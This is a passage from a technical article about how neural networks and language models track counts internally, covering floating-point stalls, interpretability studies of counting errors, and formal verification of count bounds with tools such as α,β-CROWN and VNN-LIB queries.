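The standard rule for ties rounds to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, which in both cases is the lower one, so the counter stays at its old value however many more brackets open. Subtraction still works, because both formats can represent the next number down. After 300 opening brackets, a bfloat16 counter holds 256, and it returns to 0 after 256 closing brackets, with 44 brackets still open. Smaller steps don't help, because the gaps between representable numbers shrink along with the numbers. A counter that rises by 0.5 stalls at 128, again after 256 steps.

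The 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, so a counter that adds 1 at each step stalls only at 16,777,216. A network that stores its state in this format is unlikely to reach that limit. The limit depends on the format that stores the state between steps, because hardware may do the addition at higher precision.

The stall also qualifies the claim that LSTMs and ReLU networks can count without limit. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that a finite-precision ReLU network with one hidden layer is only as powerful as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill (2019) instead lets the number of binary digits grow with the logarithm of the input length. An LSTM then behaves like a counting machine, while GRUs and simple tanh networks remain finite automata. The assumption is fairly mild, since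 counting to a million takes only 20 binary digits, but bfloat16 doesn't meet it.

A range certificate proving that the count never exceeds 256 rules out the stall in bfloat16, and a monitor can raise an alarm as the reading approaches that value. If engineers set the limit at 300 instead, the stored value stops at 256 and never triggers the alarm. An analysis that assumes exact arithmetic would also miss the stall, because it would compute 256 + 1 as 257.

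### Misleading inputs

A counter that adds perfectly still goes wrong if the input triggers the wrong step or makes the count start in the wrong place, as the inserted "@@" did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ordinary words can have a similar effect. Venkatesh gave two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, a list of nine copies of "apple" and one "banana" and asked how often "apple" occurred. Both models count ten apples correctly, but both gave a wrong answer when the banana was near the middle of the list. The smaller model answered 10, as if the banana were an apple. Yet in 10 of its 36 layers, the banana received much more attention than the average apple, so the model had distinguished the odd word but did not correct its answer. Venkatesh fitted the count probes to lists of identical words and lists of entirely different words, so it is unclear whether the internal count for this mixed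 list was 9 or 10. If it was 9, the error was an output failure.

Training can also produce a counter that works only on typical inputs. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to keep a running total modulo some number. The models first learned to write out every intermediate total. The training then removed these totals a few at a time, until the models gave the final one directly. As the models did more of the calculation internally, their accuracy fell on inputs drawn from a different distribution, for example with a bias in the sum of the numbers. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the models had learned shortcuts instead of the step-by-step calculation.

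No range check could detect these errors, because a total modulo 6 lies between 0 and 5 whether it is right or wrong. Range checks are only slightly more useful for ordinary counts, because one misread symbol shifts the count by one. The count would leave its range only if the misleading input occurred many times or the count was already close to a limit.

### Correct counts and wrong answers

Four studies from 2026 found language models that represent the correct count internally but output a wrong one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on how often a letter occurs in a word. The table lists the models in which each study examined counting.

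| Study | What the models counted | Models (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | A letter in a word | Llama 3.2 (3), Llama 3.1 (8), Qwen2.5 (3, 7), Gemma 2 (2, 9) |
| Venkatesh | Copies of a word | Llama 3.2 (1, 3), Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3, 7) |
| Garcia | Mainly animals and objects named in a text | Pythia (0.4), Mistral (7), Qwen3 (8, 14) |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | Items in a list | Qwen2.5 (14, 32, 72), Gemma 2 (27), OLMo 2 (32), Llama 3.1 (70), R1-Distill-Qwen (32) |

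The correct answer in the letter task was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than the 33 per cent that guessing would give. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1. Datta and colleagues still found the letter counts in the early and middle layers using probes. They then copied activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another to measure how much each component raised or lowered the correct answer's score. The feed-forward blocks in the last two layers and some attention heads in the last layer lowered it. The larger models showed the same pattern.

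Venkatesh also attributes counting errors to late feed-forward blocks. Asked to count ten copies of "apple", the 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered 8 and the 3-billion-parameter model answered 14. Setting the block's output to zero in the smaller model changed some answers but never gave the right one. In the larger model, replacing the block's output with an average from other prompts gave the right answer for lists of 9 and 11 words, but gave 11 for a list of ten. The larger model counted ten words correctly when they were separated by commas, line breaks or vertical bars, so the block's effect seems to depend on the list's format.

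Garcia argues that no component has to suppress anything, because the output layer doesn't read the direction in which the model stores the count. To test this, Garcia retrained only the nine rows of Qwen3-8B's output matrix that produce the scores for the digits 1 to 9. Accuracy rose from 13.7 to 60.7 per cent when the model had to choose among those digits, but was zero when it could generate any text. Training a small add-on to the attention weights gave 83.1 per cent accuracy in free generation, which suggests that much of the problem lies before the output layer.

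The studies disagree about the cause, and the interventions do not fully support either account. Disabling the block failed to reveal the right answer in at least one of the two Llama models, which suggests that suppression is not the whole explanation. The output layer does not seem to be the only problem either, because retraining its digit rows did not also fix free generation.

Ait Hou and colleagues give good reason to doubt that there is a single cause. The seven models they tested made different kinds of errors on the same prompts. Several Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B tended to answer with a nearby even number when the true length was odd. Multiplying the output of a late feed-forward block by −0.5 corrected 20 to 25 per cent of these errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma. Even in Qwen, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Making the model enumerate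 the items before giving the total raised accuracy to at least 97 per cent in the three models for which they report the test. The four studies also used different tasks and mostly different models, so each account may be right for the cases it describes.

A range check cannot detect a failure when the internal count is correct. A monitor could compare its reading of the count with the number in the answer, but only if the answer contains one. When a model breaks lines, the count never appears in the text, and its only visible sign is where the newline falls.

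## Writing the property to be proved

Verification tools prove statements about a network's inputs and outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the usual form, which pairs a condition on the input with a condition on the output. The tool has to show that every input meeting the first condition gives an output meeting the second. A count inside the network is not an output, so engineers have to add a readout that turns it into one. They therefore have three things to choose: the input set, the readout and the safe range. Let *S* be the input set, *h*ₜ(*s*) the activations at position *t* of a string *s*, *r* the readout, and *L* and *U* the limits of the safe range. The property is then

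for every *s* in *S* and every position *t* in *s*:  *L* ≤ *r*(*h*ₜ(*s*)) ≤ *U*

The table gives these choices for two invented examples. The first is an LSTM that adds about 1 to one entry of its cell state for each opening bracket and subtracts about 1 for each closing one. The second is a small transformer that, like the one Chaudhari trained, breaks lines at a fixed width, here 80 characters.

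| | Bracket counter | Character counter |
|---|---|---|
| Input set | *B*: strings of up to 20 symbols from "(", ")" and "a", with a depth between 0 and 4 throughout | *C*: token sequences of up to 80 characters that follow a newline and contain no other newline |
| Readout | The cell-state entry *c* | A linear probe, *w*·*h* + *b* |
| Safe range | −0.5 to 4.5 | −0.5 to 80.5 |

Written out, the two properties are

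for every *s* in *B* and every *t*:  −0.5 ≤ *c*ₜ(*s*) ≤ 4.5

for every *s* in *C* and every *t*:  −0.5 ≤ *w*·*h*ₜ(*s*) + *b* ≤ 80.5

The limits lie half a unit outside the permitted counts because a learned counter is approximate, and a reading of 4.2 still rounds to 4.

### Which inputs the proof covers

Most verification research proves properties over a small ball or box around one known input, such as all images that differ from a given picture by at most 1/255 in any pixel value. For text, the ball surrounds the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification tools that includes a text benchmark called safeNLP. The benchmark's creators altered sentences in ways that kept their meaning, converted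 every version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all versions of a sentence. The tool must prove that a small classifier gives the correct answer throughout the box.

Such a box describes only small disturbances of a familiar sentence, and most points in it don't correspond to any text. It is particularly unhelpful for counting, because a box around a line of ten tokens contains only inputs of ten tokens, so a proof for it doesn't cover longer lines. An engineer could centre the box on an unusual string instead, but would first have to think of that string.

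A finite set of token strings can include unfamiliar inputs if they are listed. If the set is small, the model can be run on every string, so no verification tool is needed. Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 pairs of characters into one prompt. The 95 printable ASCII characters form only 9,025 ordered pairs, so running the model on all of them would settle the question for that prompt. Longer strings soon become too numerous for this. With three possible symbols at each position, there are about 3.5 billion strings of length 20 and about 10¹⁹ of length 40.

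The set of all strings up to a given length or nesting depth is the only one of these options that includes strings nobody thought of. Verification tools generally work with continuous ranges, so the engineer has to describe the strings in numbers. For the bracket counter, each symbol can be represented by three numbers, one each for "(", ")" and "a", with the matching number set to 1 and the others to 0. The engineer then lets each number vary between 0 and 1 and requires each group of three to sum to 1. The depth limit becomes a linear condition requiring that, at every position, the sum of the "(" numbers so far minus the sum of the ")" numbers so far is between 0 and 4.

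This larger set also contains mixtures, such as a symbol that is half an opening bracket and half a letter. A proof for the larger set still covers every real string, but a counterexample may be a mixture that no text could produce. SAT ReLU, one of the contest's synthetic benchmarks, avoids a similar problem by giving its networks a second output that is positive whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1. A counterexample counts only if this output is zero or less. The same method would exclude mixed symbols, but it would probably make the query harder.

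A proof about all strings still covers only a given alphabet and maximum length. A proof for strings over "(", ")" and "a" does not cover "@@", and a proof for strings of up to 100 tokens would not have caught the LSTMs that first failed, on average, at token 917. The alphabet and maximum length should therefore come from what the deployed system accepts, not from the training data, and a monitor can check that real inputs stay within them.

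With a recurrent network, the input set can consist of internal states instead of strings. The contest's cersyve benchmark does this for control systems, and its queries cover a whole bounded state space of two to six dimensions. A proof that covers every permitted state and every next symbol could apply to strings of any length, provided no step leads outside the permitted states.

### Deriving the safe range from the layers that use the count

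The safe range depends on what later layers do with the value. In the LSTM, they receive the tanh of the value, which is 0.9951 for a count of 3, 0.9993 for 4 and 0.9999 for 5. Suppose the next layer can distinguish two tanh values only if they differ by at least 0.001. It can then separate counts of 3 and 4, whose tanh values differ by 0.0043, but not 4 and 5, whose tanh values differ by 0.0006. The upper limit in the table is therefore 4.5. If the input set allowed a depth of 5, even a perfect counter would violate the property, and the violation would reflect a real failure because the network would treat 5 open brackets as 4.

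Another layer might use the same count only to check whether any bracket is open. The upper limit for that layer could be far higher, but the count would have to be accurate near zero. When several layers use a count, the safe range is the set of values that work for all of them.

A transformer rarely allows such a simple calculation, but the substitution experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests a way to measure the range. In that prompt, the line was 50 characters wide and the count was 42. Adding "aluminum" and its preceding space, which take up 9 characters, would bring the count to 51. At a count of 41, the word would just fit, so a model that uses the count correctly should switch from the word to a newline between 41 and 42. Researchers could substitute every count from 0 upwards, with many different words and prompts, to find where the switch stops happening in the right place. The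 result would be an estimate, because it would cover only the prompts they tried.

To find the safe range, an engineer can treat the later layers as a separate network whose input is the count. If a tool proves that this network decides correctly for every value between *L* and *U*, the engineer can widen the limits and try again until the proof fails. The last range proved safe is then the output condition for the first half of the network and the input condition for the second, so the two proofs together cover the whole network. Because the second half receives a full activation vector rather than just the count, the first proof must also limit the vector's distance from the curve of counts.

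The largest value seen in training is an easier choice of limit, but it can be too low or too high, because training data don't show which values the later layers learned to use. The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on counts of up to 100 worked well up to 256, so a limit of 100 would have raised false alarms on more than 150 counts that it handled correctly. Their GRU, trained on the same counts, made errors from 39, so the same limit would have passed counts between 39 and 100 as safe although the GRU was unreliable there.

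### Adding a reference count

A readout that returns 0 for every input satisfies both properties above. It never leaves the safe range, and it never counts anything. To exclude such cases, the property needs a reference count *n*ₜ(*s*), the true count calculated directly from the input:

- **Bracket counter.** *n*ₜ(*s*) is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets among the first *t* symbols.
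- **Character counter.** *n*ₜ(*s*) is the total length of the tokens since the last newline, including the current token.

The property then limits the error instead of the value:

for every *s* in *S* and every position *t* in *s*:  |*r*(*h*ₜ(*s*)) − *n*ₜ(*s*)| ≤ *ε*

If *ε* is below 0.5, the reading always rounds to the true count. If the true count lies between 0 and *N*, the error bound also proves that the reading lies between −*ε* and *N* + *ε*. This is a range certificate, and the engineer only has to check that those limits fall inside the safe range.

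Weiss and colleagues describe a drifting counter that rises by 0.99 at each opening bracket and falls by 0.98 at each closing one. It shows how much stronger an error bound is than a range bound. After *u* opening and *d* closing brackets, the counter reads 0.99*u* − 0.98*d*, while the true depth is *u* − *d*, so the error is 0.02*d* − 0.01*u*. For strings of up to *T* symbols in which no closing bracket comes before its opening one, the reading always lies between 0 and *T*. A range certificate with those limits is therefore correct for every length, however far the counter has drifted. The size of the error stays below 0.5 only up to *T* = 49. The error bound can't be proved for *T* = 50, because a string of 50 opening brackets gives a reading of 49.5.

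For line breaking, the acceptable error depends on where the next word would end. If it would end 12 characters before the edge of the line, an error of 5 doesn't change the decision, but if it would end 2 characters before the edge, it can. A certificate with *ε* = 5 therefore guarantees the right decision only for words that end more than 5 characters from the edge, assuming that the later layers make no errors.

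The engineer must also define the true count. In program code, a bracket inside a quoted string does not open anything, so the reference count should exclude it. If the engineer decides that a line in a git diff starts at "@@", then counting from "@@" is correct there, even though it disrupted the line break in the "aluminum" prompt. A proof cannot check these choices, because it only compares the network with the engineer's definition.

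### Posing the query to an existing tool

Most verification tools accept a network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that stores the network as a graph of operations. They accept the property in VNN-LIB, a query language made for specifying such properties. Neither was designed for internal counts, but a few changes to the network file make the count an ordinary output.

The engineer deletes every layer after the one whose activations the readout uses, then appends the readout. A linear probe is one more affine layer. For an LSTM, the engineer must first unroll the network by copying its step once for each symbol, which gives a network without loops for one fixed string length. Every prefix of a string in *B* is also in *B*, so 20 queries, one for each length, cover every position in every string, even though each query is only about the final position.

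The file's inputs must also be something the engineer can describe. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) notes that existing specification languages mostly require the user's variables to be direct inputs of the network, which rules out properties of data before conversion. The engineer can avoid this limit for text by keeping the embedding step in the file as a matrix multiplication. The inputs are then the numbers that select each symbol, and the engineer can write conditions on them.

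For strings of 20 symbols, the core of the query looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0:

```
(declare-network counter
  (declare-input  X real [20,3])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.0) (<= X[0,0] 1.0)))
; the same for the other 59 entries of X, then the
; conditions on the sums and on the depth

(assert (or (< Y[0] -0.5) (> Y[0] 4.5)))
```

A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, as Ladner and colleagues explain, so the last line describes a reading outside the safe range. If the tool finds the query unsatisfiable, no permitted input produces such a reading and the property holds. If an engineer wrote the safe range in that line instead, the answer would be useless, because a single normal string would satisfy the query.

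The type `real` explicitly allows a tool to calculate as if the network used exact numbers, although the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) introduced it because many tools calculate this way. Using it means accepting that the result may be unsound. For example, a proof could miss the bfloat16 counter that stalls at 256. Declaring a type such as `float32` instead specifies the network's actual arithmetic.

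### When the property relates inputs to outputs

An error bound compares the reading with a count calculated from the input, which was awkward to express in the first version of VNN-LIB. Ladner and colleagues include linear constraints among the things that version could not express. But Roy and colleagues list the same arithmetic operations for both the first and second versions, so part of the obstacle may have been the tools. The language had no formal grammar, and the tools had implemented incompatible variants of it.

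The contest's LinearizeNN benchmark contains the usual workaround. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft, and the property is that the output stays within a margin of a linear function of the input. The benchmark adds a skip connection, which carries the inputs past the other layers to the end of the network, and a linear layer that combines them with the output. The same construction works for a counter. A side branch multiplies each "(" entry by 1 and each ")" entry by −1, then sums the results to get the reference count. A final layer subtracts this count from the reading, and the query checks whether the difference can leave the range from −0.5 to 0.5. For a character count, the branch multiplies each token's entry by the token's length. This stays linear only if the position of the last newline is fixed, so the engineer needs a separate query for each position.

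Engineers can also build a calculation into the network when the query language lacks the necessary functions. One power-grid benchmark does this for sines and cosines, and engineers could do the same for the distance from a curve of counts. The learned-index problems in another benchmark, NN4Sys, avoid the relation by pairing each small input interval with its own output interval. For a counter, that would mean one query for each true count.

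With all these workarounds, the tool verifies a different file from the one that runs in deployment. Roy and colleagues raise this objection to merged networks, and it applies equally to a network cut at the count. At the least, the engineer should run both files on the same inputs and compare the internal values.

Version 2.0, announced in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025), removes much of the need for surgery on the network. A `declare-hidden` line names an internal result of the original network, and assertions can combine it with inputs and outputs, so the query can contain both the readout and the reference count. Engineers can also declare a second copy of the network with `equal-to`. They could then check whether one extra opening bracket always raises the reading by between 0.5 and 1.5, which is useful even where the true count is hard to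 define.

Tools do not have to support all of this. In the 2026 contest, they handled most queries in the new version but used the old one for queries with unrecognized constructs. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* lists the features that each registered tool is declared to support. If no suitable tool accepts hidden values, cutting the network remains the practical choice.

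## Bounding the variable through one pass of the network

A verification tool bounds a count by passing a description of the input set through the network one layer at a time, as Urban's example did with intervals. The family of shapes that a tool can use for these descriptions is its abstract domain. Richer shapes give tighter bounds but take longer to compute. A network with two inputs is enough to compare them:

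*x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie in [−1, 1]

*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂

*z* = ReLU(*y*₁) + ReLU(*y*₂)

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses the same two sums to show what information intervals lose. Suppose *z* is the reading of a small counter with a safe range of −0.5 to 2.5. If both sums are positive, *z* equals 2*x*₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, *z* equals that sum, which is also at most 2. Since *z* is never negative, its true range is 0 to 2, which is within the safe range, but only some methods can prove this.

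| Method | What it stores | Bounds on *z* | Proves the safe range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lowest and highest value of each neuron | 0 to 4 | No |
| Zonotopes | Each neuron as a sum of shared unknowns | −1 to 3 | No |
| Linear bounds, fixed slopes | A linear function below each neuron and one above | −2 to 3 | No |
| Linear bounds, optimized slopes | The same, with adjustable lower functions | 0 to 3 | No |
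| General polyhedra | Any linear inequalities between neurons | 0 to 2 | Yes |
| Linear bounds with splitting | Separate bounds for each case | 0 to 2 | Yes |

### Intervals

An interval has a centre *μ* and a radius *r*, which is half its width. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for an affine layer in this form:

*μ*(new) = *Wμ* + *b*  and  *r*(new) = |*W*|*r*

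Here |*W*| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU turns [*l*, *u*] into [max(0, *l*), max(0, *u*)]. In the example, *y*₁ and *y*₂ both have centre 0 and radius 2, so each ReLU output lies in [0, 2] and *z* lies in [0, 4]. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

For *z* to reach 4, *y*₁ and *y*₂ would both have to be 2, which would require *x*₂ to be 1 and −1 at once. A better interval rule would still give a bound of 4, because the smallest box that contains every reachable pair of ReLU outputs is the square from 0 to 2 in both directions, which includes the corner (2, 2), where *z* would be 4.

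Intervals lose more precision as depth grows. If the affine layer in the example is applied ten times in a row with no ReLUs, the true values lie between −32 and 32, but intervals give −1,024 to 1,024. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a similar effect in classifiers of handwritten digits when they replaced some tighter bounds inside the networks with intervals. The final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

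### Zonotopes

A zonotope writes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, called noise symbols, which can each take any value from −1 to 1:

neuron = *c* + *g*₁*ε*₁ + *g*₂*ε*₂ + …

Two neurons that depend on the same input share its symbol, so the analysis records how they vary together. An affine layer applies its weights to these expressions without approximation error. In the example, *x*₁ = *ε*₁ and *x*₂ = *ε*₂, so *y*₁ = *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ and *y*₂ = *ε*₁ − *ε*₂.

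A ReLU whose input is never negative leaves the expression unchanged, and one whose input is never positive replaces it with 0. Errors arise only when the input can have either sign, so that *l* < 0 < *u*. Researchers call such a ReLU unstable. Singh and colleagues describe a common rule, which encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a new noise symbol for the gap between them:

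ReLU(*y*) → *λy* + *m*/2 + (*m*/2)*ε*(new), where *λ* = *u*/(*u* − *l*) and *m* = −*lu*/(*u* − *l*)

With *l* = −2 and *u* = 2, *λ* is 0.5 and *m* is 1. The two ReLU outputs and their sum become

ReLU(*y*₁) → 0.5*ε*₁ + 0.5*ε*₂ + 0.5 + 0.5*ε*₃

ReLU(*y*₂) → 0.5*ε*₁ − 0.5*ε*₂ + 0.5 + 0.5*ε*₄

*z* → 1 + *ε*₁ + 0.5*ε*₃ + 0.5*ε*₄

The symbol *ε*₂ cancels, which lowers the upper bound to 3. The lower bound falls to −1, worse than the interval result, because the lower of the two parallel lines goes below zero. Since both analyses are sound, a tool can run both and keep the better limit at each end, here 0 and 3. The computation a zonotope requires grows with the number of symbols, and every unstable ReLU adds one.

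Shared symbols are useful for comparing two quantities, such as a reading and its reference count. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a classifier's first output must exceed its second. Their zonotope analysis puts the first between 0.56 and 2.05 and the second between −1.05 and 1.64. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove this. But when they subtract the second expression from the first before calculating a range, the difference is at least 0.11, which proves the property. An engineer who wants to bound a counter's error should likewise have the tool bound the difference directly, using the extra subtraction layer described earlier.

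### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a version called CROWN, and another method, DeepPoly, uses the same kind of bounds. Both replace an unstable ReLU with two lines that need not be parallel:

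*αy* ≤ ReLU(*y*) ≤ *u*(*y* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), for any slope *α* between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope in the permitted range gives a sound bound.

To bound *z* from above, the tool works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its lower line, then substitutes the formula of the affine layer before it. It repeats this until only the inputs remain. In the example, the upper line is 0.5*y* + 1, so

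*z* ≤ (0.5*y*₁ + 1) + (0.5*y*₂ + 1) = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The *x*₂ terms cancel before the tool calculates any numerical limit. As *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes, the method adds no error when every layer is linear, so ten copies of the affine layer would give the exact range of −32 to 32.

The upper line depends on *l* and *u*, so the tool must first bound the input of every ReLU, normally by the same backward procedure. For a network with *m* layers of *n* neurons, Zhang and colleagues report that the total computation time is on the order of *m*²*n*³. Doubling the width therefore multiplies this by about eight, and doubling the depth by about four. They still bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

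Their method also covers the sigmoid and tanh, which an LSTM counter needs. Where the input is never negative, tanh curves downwards, so a straight line between the two ends of its graph lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. When the input can have either sign, the upper line starts at the left end and touches the curve to the right of zero, and the lower line mirrors this. A search finds the points of contact. In their tests on large networks, bounding these functions took only about 20 per cent more time than bounding ReLU. An LSTM also multiplies its gates by other values, and bounding those products needs further rules.

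### Optimizing the slopes

CROWN sets each lower slope to 1 if *u* is at least as large as −*l*, and to 0 otherwise. This rule minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU, but it can be a poor choice for the property being proved. In the example, CROWN sets both slopes to 1, which gives *z* ≥ *y*₁ + *y*₂ = 2*x*₁ ≥ −2. If both slopes are *α*, the bound is −2*α*, so setting them to 0 raises the bound to the true minimum of 0.

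*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) made the slopes adjustable. Its method, α-CROWN, calculates how the final bound changes with each slope and improves all the slopes by gradient steps, much as training improves weights. The method can stop at any time, because every permitted slope gives a sound bound.

The standard alternative is linear programming, which finds the exact maximum or minimum of a linear function under linear constraints. It needs fixed values of *l* and *u* for every ReLU. If α-CROWN uses the same fixed values, its bound can at best match the linear program's. But α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes that determine *l* and *u* in later layers, so its bound is sometimes tighter. Xu and colleagues also found α-CROWN 10 to 100 times faster, because it runs efficiently on graphics processors.

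In the example, optimizing slopes does not lower the upper bound of 3. Both ReLUs have positive weights, so the calculation uses only their upper lines, and the limits −2 and 2 on their inputs are already exact.

### The limit of treating each ReLU separately

The inequalities *a* ≥ 0, *a* ≥ *y* and *a* ≤ *u*(*y* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*) define a triangle, which is the smallest convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains the whole graph of an unstable ReLU with output *a*. Star sets, another abstract domain, keep all three inequalities and use linear programming to find the exact maximum they allow. In the example, that maximum is still 3, because at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 both sums are 1 and each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5, although each ReLU actually outputs 1.

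Therefore, every method that encloses each ReLU in its own convex region, using only the range of that ReLU's input, gives a bound of at least 3 here. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex relaxation barrier. More computing time helps only if the tool uses it to split the problem or to describe several neurons together.

General polyhedra do the latter. They store any finite list of linear inequalities between neurons and pass exactly through affine layers. At a ReLU, the analysis divides the polyhedron into a part where *y* ≥ 0 and the output is *y*, and a part where *y* ≤ 0 and the output is 0. It then computes the smallest polyhedron that contains both parts. In the example, the result includes these two inequalities:

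ReLU(*y*₁) ≤ 1 + *x*₂  and  ReLU(*y*₂) ≤ 1 − *x*₂

The first inequality holds because *x*₁ is at most 1 and 1 + *x*₂ is never negative, and the second holds for similar reasons. Adding them gives *z* ≤ 2, so polyhedra are enough to prove the limit of 2.5 without splitting. The triangles don't imply these inequalities because they relate each ReLU output only to its own input *y*, not to *x*₁ and *x*₂ individually.

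According to Singh and colleagues, the most precise ReLU step for polyhedra requires exponential computation, which rules it out for larger networks. Multi-neuron methods compromise by treating small groups of ReLUs jointly and combining the results. Larger groups give tighter bounds but require more computation.

### Branch and bound

The other way past the barrier is to split the problem into cases and bound each one until all are settled. Within a case where *y* ≥ 0, the ReLU is simply *y*, and within a case where *y* < 0 it is 0, so its error disappears. To prove that *z* is at most 2.5, the tool proceeds as follows:

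1. Without splitting, the upper bound is 3, which is too high. The tool splits on the sign of *y*₁.
2. Where *y*₁ < 0, *z* ≤ 0.5*y*₂ + 1 ≤ 2. This case is settled.
3. Where *y*₁ ≥ 0, *z* ≤ *y*₁ + 0.5*y*₂ + 1 = 1.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 1 ≤ 3. This is still too high, so the tool splits on the sign of *y*₂.
4. Where *y*₁ ≥ 0 and *y*₂ ≥ 0, *z* = 2*x*₁ ≤ 2. Where *y*₁ ≥ 0 and *y*₂ < 0, *z* = *y*₁ ≤ 2. Both cases are settled.

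If the safe range ended at 1.5, the tool would instead report a counterexample, such as *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, where *z* is 2.

A tool can also split the range of an input. Even interval bounds can prove the limit of 2.5 once the square of possible inputs is divided into 16 equal squares. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The bracket counter for strings of 20 symbols has 60 input numbers, and halving the range of each once would produce about 10¹⁸ boxes. Splitting on ReLUs is usually better for networks with many inputs, although the number of cases can still double with each split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the scalability of the whole method as depending on which ReLU is chosen for each split.

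Plain linear bound propagation can fail to prove a true limit because it changes the ReLUs in each case without restricting the inputs to match. For example, when both sums are at least 0, *z* = 2*x*₁ and *x*₁ cannot be negative, so the lower limit of −0.5 holds. But the tool computes the bound over the whole input square and gets −2, with no unstable ReLUs left to split. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete for this reason. They restored completeness by solving a linear program when the fast method can make no further progress.

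Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the conditions in the fast calculation. For any multipliers *β*₁ and *β*₂ that are not negative, the following holds throughout the case:

*z* ≥ 2*x*₁ − *β*₁*y*₁ − *β*₂*y*₂

The right-hand side subtracts amounts that cannot be negative, so it never exceeds *z*. With both multipliers equal to 1, it becomes 2*x*₁ − 2*x*₁ = 0, and the lower bound rises from −2 to 0. The tool optimizes the multipliers together with the slopes. If no input meets all of a case's conditions, larger multipliers can raise the bound without limit, and the tool can discard the case. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with this method, called β-CROWN, is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

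They also measured how much splitting helps. For each method, the table gives the average time per image and the share of 1,000 handwritten digits for which the method proved that no small change to the image alters a correct classification. Attacks that search for harmful changes give an upper limit on that share.

| Method | Five layers of 100 neurons | Small convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
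| CROWN/DeepPoly | 16.0% (0.7 s) | 15.8% (3 s) |
| kPoly (multi-neuron) | 44.1% (307 s) | 34.7% (477 s) |
| PRIMA (multi-neuron) | 51.0% (159 s) | 59.8% (42 s) |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound | 69.9% (102 s) | 72.7% (7 s) |
| Highest possible share | 84.2% | 73.2% |

Splitting with quickly computed bounds did better than the more elaborate multi-neuron descriptions on both networks. The running times are less comparable because the methods ran on different hardware. On the fully connected network, β-CROWN also used an exact solver to tighten some of the inner-layer bounds. That network has only 500 hidden neurons, yet about 14 per cent of the images remained undecided.

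Current tools combine splitting with joint constraints. Ladner and colleagues list two methods that do this, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, among the components of the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN, the tool built on this line of work. Both add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities linking several neurons, such as ReLU(*y*₁) + ReLU(*y*₂) ≤ 2 in the example. Another addition discards parts of a case that the tool has already ruled out. The tool's developers report in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that this reduced the total running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

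For a counter that uses tanh or sigmoid, splitting tightens the bounds but never removes the error, because the function is still curved within each piece. α,β-CROWN supports such splits through its GenBaB component. Singh and colleagues note that verification is undecidable in general for networks that aren't piecewise linear, so a tool may never settle a query about an LSTM whose true maximum is exactly at the limit.

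### Exact encodings and NP-completeness

Another approach is to describe the network exactly and give the description to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input *y* and output *a*, a standard encoding adds a variable *d* that is either 0 or 1:

*a* ≥ 0,  *a* ≥ *y*,  *a* ≤ *ud*,  *a* ≤ *y* − *l*(1 − *d*)

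These conditions force *a* to equal *y* when *d* is 1 and to equal 0 when *d* is 0. With two such variables, the solver finds the true maximum of 2 in the example. If *d* could take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions would describe the triangle again and the maximum would be 3. Solvers normally start from this relaxed problem and split on the values of *d*, so they too use a form of branch and bound. Tight values of *l* and *u* make the relaxed problem more accurate, so for smaller networks α,β-CROWN computes them with α-CROWN before it calls such a solver.

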